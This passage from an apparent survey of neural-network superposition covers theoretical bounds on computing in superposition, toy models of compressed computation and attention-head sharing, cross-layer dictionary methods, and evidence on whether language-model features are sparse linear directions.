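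This grows very slowly with n but is already enormous for a million features, where Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion. With an error of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons needed grows with n, but doesn't tell us what a real layer could do.

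The construction needs a wider layer if the inputs are themselves in superposition, because the layer must read each input along its own direction and every neuron adds up small reading errors from its whole group. Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of about √n / ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough.

Errors also build up when one layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that push each feature's value back toward 0 or 1. With this correction, a network of width m can imitate a logical circuit with about m^1.5 gates per layer. This holds for nearly all sparse inputs and for very deep circuits. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument for this result is a proof sketch.

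If real networks correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should have little effect. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 that found this pattern, which they call weak evidence of error correction. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), newer perturbation experiments on large language models also suggest error correction for specific features.

### A limit of about the square of the width

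Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They considered an architecture that, with suitable parameters, can compute any list of T pairwise ANDs in any order. For almost all orderings of such a list, the parameters need at least on the order of T log T bits.

The idea is to count the possible tasks. Three ANDs, such as AB, CD and EF, can appear at the outputs in six different orders. Each order needs different parameters, so there must be at least six parameter settings. For T outputs there must be at least T! settings, and telling them apart takes log₂ T! bits, roughly T log₂ T.

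Adler and Shavit present this as Alice sending a message to Bob, much like the proof that one attention layer cannot solve the induction task. Alice encodes her message as an ordering of the ANDs and sends Bob the parameters of a network that computes them in that order. Bob runs the network on every input, sees which output responds to which pair, and recovers the ordering. The parameters therefore cannot in general be shorter than the message.

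The limit on width follows from two further assumptions. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with an m × m matrix, and uses a fixed number of bits per parameter, it can hold only about m² bits. The number of outputs is then at most proportional to

m² / log m

For example, 1,000 ANDs require about 8,530 bits, so a network with one matrix of 8-bit parameters must have a width of at least 33. A million ANDs require about 18.5 million bits and a width of about 1,520. Storing features takes much less width than computing with them, because the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with width when the number active at once is fixed.

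Adler and Shavit's bound still holds if the network fails on any fixed fraction below one half of the inputs that activate a listed pair. They test only these inputs because, when the list contains a small share of all pairs, most inputs with two active features should give zero at every output, so a network that always outputs zero would be nearly perfect.

They also constructed a network that nearly reaches the limit, with a width proportional to √T log T. It gives exact answers, keeps both inputs and outputs in superposition, and can be repeated for as many steps as needed. The basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log n. For ten active inputs, k2ᵏ is 10,240.

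When each input is used in only a few ANDs, every output has its own random set of neurons, which receive both of that output's inputs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit report that small networks trained on logical formulas learn a similar arrangement. Most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer.

### Why the two results are compatible

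Universal AND seems to violate this lower bound, which requires a width of at least the square root of the number of outputs. With n inputs there are about n²/2 outputs, and Hänni and colleagues compute them with a width of about √n, roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs.

The lower bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any list in a large family, whereas universal AND is a single fixed task. Adler and Shavit's own bound for unordered lists makes the difference clear. If the order doesn't matter, the parameters only have to specify which T of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compute, which takes at least

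T log₂( n(n − 1) / 2T )

bits. When the list contains every pair, the logarithm is zero, because nothing is left to specify.

The order has to be recorded somewhere, and universal AND records it in the directions for reading the outputs. There is one direction for every pair, and the layer's width does not include them. If a network had to pick out particular ANDs and pass them on in compressed form, the weights that did this would count toward its size. Shi and colleagues add that approximate answers do not explain the gap, since thresholding makes any reading with an error below 1/2 exact.

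Adler and Shavit take their result as a limit on how far one can shrink a model without making it less capable. This would follow only if the smaller model had to be able to compute any task in the family. But a trained model computes one function, which might have a short description. Still, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) reached a similar conclusion about which resource matters in *Circuits in Superposition*. They found that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons. They later corrected some of the mathematics but kept the main conclusion.

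### Do trained networks learn to do this?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist. Researchers have disagreed about whether training finds them, and the dispute has centered on one small network. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three of the main papers in that dispute.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a model's weights into components. The network has 50 neurons and must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. A fixed random matrix first spreads the features over a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and a residual connection carries the xᵢ part of the answer past the neurons.

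The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Each ignored feature adds an average loss of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they gave it a separate name, compressed computation.

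Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The random directions in the residual stream are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection leaks a little of every feature into the other outputs. The neurons have to correct the leaks, which makes the task equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on

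y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections. The target therefore includes a linear mixture of the inputs that nobody had intended.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. With M set to zero, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.083 on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued training without it, the loss went straight back to that level. With random matrices, the loss fell as the typical entry size increased to about 0.03, then rose. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplified most.

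This is strong evidence that the advantage came from the mixture, although Shi and colleagues note that each curve comes from a single run. The mechanism is only partly understood. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from M alone, which performed better than the obvious solution but worse than the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). With the usual squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

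An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another has nearly the same total squared error as an error of 0.7 on both (1 versus 0.98). With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so the higher exponent strongly favors spreading the error.

| | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Features learned | 50 of 100 | All 100 |
| Variation in error between features (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.999 | 0.031 |

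Exponents from 2.5 to 8 all gave similarly even errors. In the fourth-power network, each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights are about 0.34 on its own neurons and about −0.02 on the others. The set of active neurons identifies the feature. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto the neurons of another feature that uses the same number of neurons, the strongest output always switched to the second feature.

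Under the fourth-power loss, solutions without superposition did at least 26 times worse than the trained network. A simplified version of the network kept the pattern of connections but replaced all the weights with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers, and it came within 13% of the trained network's loss. The trained network's outputs for active features are about 81% of the correct value, because smaller outputs also leak less into the outputs for inactive ones.

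This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but only under some conditions. Elhage and colleagues had already found shared neurons in a network trained with ordinary squared error. That network had a bias and a ReLU at its output, which can remove interference. The compressed-computation networks have neither, so sharing neurons causes more error in them, which may be why they needed a different loss. Language models are trained with yet another loss, and nobody has shown which of these small networks they resemble more.

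The learned code looks like the random groups of Hänni and colleagues, although it computes continuous values instead of ANDs. *neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) found a similar code in a network trained to report which inputs are active. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that a network trained on universal AND itself learned dense circuits rather than the sparse groups in the proof.

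### A readable feature may have no use

Hänni and colleagues also proved that if a layer with random, untrained weights is wide enough, a linear map can read the AND of every pair of sparse inputs from the layer's activations with a small error.

An example with four neurons shows why. Their weights on inputs A and B are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the other two, and halving the result gives the AND of A and B.

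| Active inputs | Neuron outputs | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

A random layer contains many neurons of each type for every pair of inputs. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out as the layer gets wider.

This affects how to interpret linear probes. In 2024, Samuel Marks reported that probes on language models could detect the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts, that is, whether exactly one of the two is present. A model seems unlikely to need all of these combinations, and Hänni and colleagues suggest that they may be a by-product of the layers' nonlinearity. The exclusive-or of a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a linear probe can read it wherever it can read a, b and a AND b.

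The theorem's reading directions come from the layer's weights, so it does not guarantee that a probe trained on limited data will find them. But it means that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model computes the feature for a purpose. Hänni and colleagues extend this warning to sparse autoencoders, because later layers may ignore some of the features that the autoencoders find.

Stronger evidence requires changing the feature and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could do this by moving activity between neurons because they had worked out the whole code. In a language model, researchers would have to find the neurons or directions that carry the computed feature, then change them without disturbing the other features that share them.

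## Does superposition also occur in attention heads and across layers?

The 2022 toy model has one hidden layer and no attention, so superposition there means that features share the dimensions of a single vector. A transformer also has a limited number of attention heads and layers, and its computations might share them in a similar way.

An attention head can copy many kinds of information at once, but at each position it has only one attention pattern, so it takes all of it from the same places. Suppose a layer with 12 heads has to learn hundreds of behaviors of the form "attend from X to Y and copy Z". It could spread each behavior over several heads and use each head for several behaviors. Researchers call this attention head superposition.

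Under superposition, someone who studied a single attention head would see parts of many behaviors but no complete one. A head with several unrelated jobs isn't enough to show superposition, because that head might do each job by itself. Several heads doing the same job, like the redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues found in a small model, aren't enough either.

### Toy models with two heads

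In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described a toy model of the effect. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, appeared unusually often. Both rules require attending to the 0, but a single head cannot output 4 in one case and 5 in the other, for the same reason as in the "keep … in bay" error. When the data contained more of these conflicting rules than the model had heads, training spread each rule over at least two heads.

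Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads can implement a large number of such rules with zero loss. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the answer that would be right if a 0 had appeared earlier. If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, the second head also attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. The task therefore requires two heads, but adding more rules does not require more heads. The team was no longer sure that superposition was the right description. Trained models did not separate the two roles this cleanly, and each head handled a share of the rules instead.

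Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe replied with a different model in *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023). In their task, the current token is always 0, and the answer depends on two earlier tokens, each between 1 and 4. Each of the ten possible unordered pairs, including repeats, has its own answer. In a trained model with two heads, one head attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other head followed the reverse order.

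Given "3 … 4 0", the first head attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so the other token must be 1, 3 or 4, and the head raises the logits for 3 paired with each of those. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and raises the logits for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets a higher logit from both heads.

However, Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head can solve the task alone if it has at least four dimensions, and theirs had five. Such a head can attend equally to both tokens and, for each one, raise the logits of every pair containing it, and slightly more for a pair of identical tokens. The correct pair then gets the highest total. A shortage of heads therefore cannot explain why the trained model divided the work. The heads do combine their outputs through interference, but that is a weaker claim than saying they are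 in superposition. Greenspan and Wynroe did not vary how rare the important tokens were, so they could not tell whether sharing increases with sparsity, as it does for features.

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly created the shortage directly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated data with five attention heads and trained a model to imitate them with two. Let Aᵢ be the attention pattern of original head i, and Oᵢ its output-value matrix. The model learns two numbers for each original head, which form a vector mᵢ. It uses these numbers to mix the five patterns into two, and to mix the five matrices into two. For an input X, the two heads together output

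Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ · mⱼ) Aᵢ X Oⱼ

The terms with i = j are the contributions of the original heads. The other terms move information that belongs with one attention pattern along another. This interference depends on the overlaps between the vectors, as it depends on WᵀW in the 2022 model, and a ReLU follows in both cases. The trained vectors formed shapes much like those in the 2022 model, but the team saw little sign of superposition unless the output-value matrices were sparse.

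This is the clearest toy example, but it takes the attention patterns as given. A real head would have to compute a mixed pattern from its queries and keys. The model also allows negative weights in the mixed patterns, whereas softmax attention weights are always positive.

### Evidence from trained models

Outsiders did much of the search for shared heads in language models. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), a team led by independent researchers, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. They trained each autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads in a layer together, so a single feature could draw on several heads.

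Researchers examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of heads have several unrelated roles. For example, one head both copied digits and completed web addresses, and removing it harmed each task more than removing any other head in its layer. These heads are polysemantic, and superposition is one possible explanation.

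The same study suggests that some heads are less redundant than they look. Two induction heads in one layer had seemed interchangeable, but one worked mainly when at least two preceding tokens matched an earlier passage. When the researchers changed real examples so that only one token matched, this head's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still averaged 0.43.

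In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, a Shanghai-based team (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for units that span attention heads. They replaced each attention layer with a much wider one, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Each unit in the wide layer writes in a single direction, and only a few units can be active at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced each layer's 12 heads, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replaced each layer's 32 heads, with 128 active at a time.

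Many of these units had narrow roles. When Llama reads "36+62=", three units bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One covers numbers from 27 to 43, another numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the last numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

He and colleagues then calculated how many original heads account for at least 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
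|---|---|
| 1 | About 1/2 |
| 2 | About 1/4 |
| 3 | About 1/8 |
| More than 3 | About 1/8 |

This breakdown, from the paper's appendix, implies that about half of the units span several heads, but the main text gives the figure as about 25%.

Even the higher figure would not prove superposition. One unit, which predicts "you" when a phrase repeats, is split almost equally across two heads, but both are induction heads, so redundancy could explain the split. The number of units is also hard to interpret. An original head in Pythia-160M can write in 64 directions, so a head with one broad behavior could break up into dozens of units. The 6,000 units also have only 96 separate sets of queries and keys, because each group of 64 units shares one set.

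In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Anthropic's own attempt at a wide replacement layer ran into training problems they could not solve. They had more success with multitoken transcoders, which reuse the original heads' attention patterns. Each feature detects something at an earlier position, moves it using a weighted combination of those patterns, and writes the result at the current position.

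Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. This is good evidence that useful descriptions of attention span several heads, and the team treated it as moderate evidence for superposition. One reason for caution is that many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single softmax head cannot attend negatively, so such a feature needs at least two heads, with one pattern subtracted from the other, even in a layer with enough heads to give each feature its own.

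### What counts as one unit of attention?

Showing that a layer has more attention behaviors than heads requires counting the behaviors, and researchers have not agreed on how to count them. The May 2023 note defined an "attentional feature" as a relationship between a pair of tokens, represented by a combination of heads. Zhengfu He and colleagues instead count each output direction as a unit.

The choice matters for induction, which could be one behavior that copies any token or thousands of behaviors that each copy one particular token. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features for individual tokens, such as one that predicts "board" when a phrase repeats. But in the multitoken transcoders, several induction features often used nearly the same combination of heads, as if they were parts of one broad behavior.

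When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by their combinations of heads, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, so there is no natural cutoff between one behavior and many. They had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

Splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations may give a more stable count of components. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method of this kind by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, in which a component can span several heads. In a 67-million-parameter model, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, even when the number available varied eightfold. But this count covers the whole model, and removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the output drastically.

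Jermyn and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem to be why heads attend where they do. When they tried to break attention patterns into simple query-key features, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more features did not improve it. Anthropic has continued to study individual heads, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining them.

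### Features built up over several layers

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each layer can find the same feature many times, because a feature usually persists in the residual stream. This repetition alone is not cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each supply part of a feature and no single layer's output identifies it.

Brian Chen and Olah described a related case in the January 2024 notes from Anthropic. In a one-layer model trained to have few active neurons, one neuron responded to "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model still made suitable predictions for each by combining the neuron's output with information already in the residual stream. Anyone who examined the neurons alone would have missed this. The notes also invited outside researchers to build a toy language model with cross-layer superposition.

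Templeton and colleagues gave cross-layer superposition as one reason for training their autoencoders on the residual stream instead of on an MLP layer. The stream can hold a complete feature even if each layer added only part of it.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for structure that spans attention layers by training sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model. One autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones needed in total for the same error. They consider this significant evidence of representations that span layers. But the total would also halve if both layers simply contained the same features, because each feature would appear twice across the separate autoencoders and once in the joint one. They chose these layers because both contained clear induction heads, so some duplication is likely.

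Anthropic researchers also developed the main tools for handling such features. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, are sparse dictionaries whose features can write to several layers. In one version, each feature reads from and writes to all of those layers. In others, each feature reads from one layer and writes either to that layer and later ones or only to later ones. Shi and colleagues report that the first version reached a lower loss on an 18-layer model than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. They also report that, with large amounts of compute, it needed about twice as much training as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

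Many crosscoder features were strong in most layers, and their directions changed gradually from layer to layer. Cross-layer superposition could cause this, but so could later layers amplifying a feature that forms in one early layer.

Cross-layer transcoders, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues presented in 2025, replace a model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can use these features to draw a graph of how they influence each other on a particular prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph cannot explain why information moved between positions. They also add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, which makes the replacement's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct.

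A cross-layer transcoder can show cross-layer structure that the network does not use. Suppose feature A in layer 3 activates feature B in layer 5, which activates feature C in layer 7. If the three almost always occur together, the transcoder can reduce its number of active features by using one layer-3 feature to write the contributions of all three. Its output stays the same, but B and C disappear from the graph. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer feature replaced a chain of seven steps. This simplification is helpful if the later steps only repeat or amplify the first, but it hides computation if they do different things.

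Blocking B in the original network would help tell these cases apart. If C also disappears, the network needed the step that the transcoder left out.

The theory of cross-layer superposition has a similar gap, as Shi and colleagues found no published limit on how many features several layers can hold jointly. The known bounds depend on the width of one hidden vector, and it is unclear which width to use for a feature spread over many layers. Placing the outputs of 18 layers end to end would give a vector 18 times as wide, but all those outputs pass through the same residual stream.

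### Superposition over time

A recurrent network has to keep earlier inputs in a state of fixed size, so features from different time steps may also share directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after τ steps. With d features, the state has to hold d(τ + 1) combinations of a feature and its age.

If the network updates its state linearly, the state at time t is

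h_t = Σₛ Σᵢ fᵢ,ₜ₋ₛ wᵢ⁽ˢ⁾

where fᵢ,ₜ₋ₛ is the value that feature i had s steps ago, and wᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ is the feature's direction after s updates. A feature can now interfere with its own earlier and later copies, even when no other feature is active.

As with an antipodal pair, a ReLU on the output removes interference from copies that the network should not output yet, provided they point away from the direction it reads its answer from. Each update turns the copies so that each one lines up with this reading direction when the network needs to output it. Trained linear networks approximated this with directions that followed a spiral. Networks with a ReLU in the update itself could also erase old inputs.

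Sharma and colleagues did much of their analysis on a state with only two dimensions. In the solutions they studied, the network usually either kept a feature at every age it needed or dropped the feature completely.

| Delay | Features kept | Combinations of feature and age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The five features form the pentagon of the 2022 toy model when there is no delay. The table describes selected solutions, since only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had the geometries under study, depending on the experiment. Nobody has established whether these solutions are common in wider networks.

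The longer delays involve superposition if one counts each feature at each age as a separate item. At a delay of 2, the network has to keep two features at three different ages, so its two dimensions hold six items. If one counts only the features, there are two in two dimensions, which is not superposition by the usual definition.

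## Are a network's features really sparse linear directions?

Whether a network has anything in superposition depends on what one counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues did not face this problem in their toy model, because they invented the features themselves. In doing so they made five assumptions:

- The features form a definite list that exists before the network does.
- Each feature is a single number.
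- The network represents each feature as a direction, and larger values lie further along it.
- Only a few features are active at once.
- Features occur mostly independently of each other.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and a model's activations are a sparse sum of such representations. Both are true of the toy model by construction, so experiments on it cannot test them. Either could be false in a language model, and much interpretability research since 2023 has relied on both.

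### How the assumptions became a method

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested training networks without superposition, or searching for the hidden directions after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why they gave up on the first approach. Suppose exactly one of four equally common features is present, and each predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, even without superposition.

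They turned to sparse autoencoders, which reverse the toy model's procedure. The toy model compresses known features into a vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts with a vector x from a trained network and looks for features that could have produced it:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a learned direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is its activation, which the autoencoder computes with a linear map and a ReLU. Training minimizes

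‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder tries to explain each vector with few directions. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a simple encoder. A more powerful search might recover features that the network itself has no way to read.

"Towards Monosemanticity" applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and argued that a typical feature was easier to interpret than a neuron. It took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

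Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Changing a feature's activation often changed the model's behavior in the way the feature's description suggested.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. They explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. The unexplained variance could come from features that the autoencoder missed, or from structure that no sparse sum can capture. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's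 incomplete reconstruction usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

These results are weak evidence that a network's own features are sparse, because the autoencoder's training loss penalizes activity and so favors a sparse description of any data.

### Circles and curves

Days of the week challenge the claim that features are one-dimensional, because they form a cycle in which Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Engels and colleagues looked for such cases by grouping directions with high cosine similarity in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as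 did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

Any two one-dimensional features together fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that are truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle places day number α at

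( cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7) )

The two coordinates that place a day on the circle depend on each other, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. They are also not mutually exclusive, because both are nonzero for most days. Real activations satisfy such definitions only approximately, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups by how irreducible they were. All three circles ranked in the top 30.

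To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. On similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then moved the model's representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains most of the information the model needs for this task.

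Engels and colleagues extend superposition to accommodate this result by replacing each direction with a small subspace. The activation becomes Σ Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the activation space. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, like the directions they replace. But the researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that people could interpret, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

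Other features seem to lie on curves. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Each sparse dictionary feature covers one stretch of the curve. Attention heads rotate the curve so that the model can compare the current count with the line's width. The same year, Alexander Modell and colleagues proposed a mathematical account of such shapes, in which the distance along the curve between two values of a concept reflects how different they are.

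A smooth curve through a few points does not show that the space between them means anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether it does for the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early layer's activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, as if the model were switching among seven separate states. At a late layer, the output changed more smoothly.

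Gupta and colleagues next looked for inputs whose representations would fall between two days. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very late on Monday" shifts the representation toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect with clock times, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it in a different direction, found by comparing late times with early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Neither sentences expressing uncertainty between two days nor about 33,000 excerpts of web text filled the gaps.

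The original picture of separate directions is more accurate for weekdays than a continuous ring, although a list of seven directions omits the order of the days. The result may not apply to quantities with many possible values, such as a character count.

### Information stored in magnitude

A circle still lies in a linear subspace. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in 2024, when they trained gated recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks stored each position's token at a different scale, roughly like

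h = v(first) + 0.1 v(second) + 0.01 v(third)

where v gives the same vector for a token in any position. The numbers here are only an illustration. To read the second token, a decoder has to identify the first and subtract it, so no fixed direction or subspace belongs to the second position. To test this description, the researchers learned a scaling factor for each position and used it to replace individual tokens in the network's memory. Larger networks stored the sequence linearly.

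This counterexample from small recurrent networks disproves the claim that neural networks represent everything as directions. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the recurrent networks had to fit a whole sequence into one state. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it probably has less need for a non-directional code.

Defenders of the linear approach can fall back on a weaker hypothesis, that models represent many important concepts as directions. This is enough for a monitor that checks for one concept, such as harmful intent, but a complete account of a network would also have to cover any information stored in other ways.

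### When interference helps

Interference is noise in the original toy model, but it can help reconstruct features that are correlated. Suppose two features always occur together, each with value 1, and the network has one dimension for both. If it uses a weight of 1/√2 to write and read each feature, the hidden value is √2 and each reading is 1, the correct value. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference. The scheme would fail only if one feature appeared alone, because both readings would then be ½.

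Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, looked for this effect with realistic correlations. They kept the 2022 paper's autoencoder but replaced its random features with the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input records which of these words occur in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the true features are known and occur together as they do in real text.

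The network often used other words in a passage as evidence that a word was present. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only active word, but it did much better when related words, such as the band members' surnames, were also present. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading of "Beatles", so the network combined helpful interference with the filtering from the original toy model.

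The twelve months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Words with related meanings also formed clusters, as they do in language models. The clusters were clear in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This fits their calculation that exploiting correlations requires squared weights that add up only to the number of dimensions, whereas filtering out interference requires a total of roughly the number of features, because each direction must have a length of about one.

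Given this finding, a circle of months could reflect how words occur together, even if the network never calculates with dates. Prieto and colleagues contrast this with value coding, in which a network represents a quantity because it needs it. They trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so co-occurrence could not have produced a map. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen, explaining 98% of their variance. Keeping only the part of the representation that encodes coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only that part lowered it to 22%. Co-occurrence and value coding produce similar plots, so telling them apart requires an intervention like this.

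Correlations also affect how much a given overlap matters. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an effective interference that, for features that are either on or off, equals the overlap between their directions times the probability that both are active. Two features with an overlap of 0.5 that are both active on one input in 1,000 have an effective interference of 0.0005. Two features with an overlap of 0.1 that are both active on one input in ten have an effective interference of 0.01, which is 20 times as much. Bounds on the largest overlap can therefore be too pessimistic when the features with the largest overlaps are rarely active together.

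### Is there one correct list of features?

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower features in a larger dictionary. If a network had a definite list of features, the larger dictionary should instead find the same ones, plus any too rare for the smaller dictionary. Multi-dimensional features are one cause of splitting. An autoencoder could describe the circle that represents the days of the week with two perpendicular axes, but most days would then activate two units. If each day has its own direction, each activates only one unit, so the sparsity penalty favors splitting the circle.

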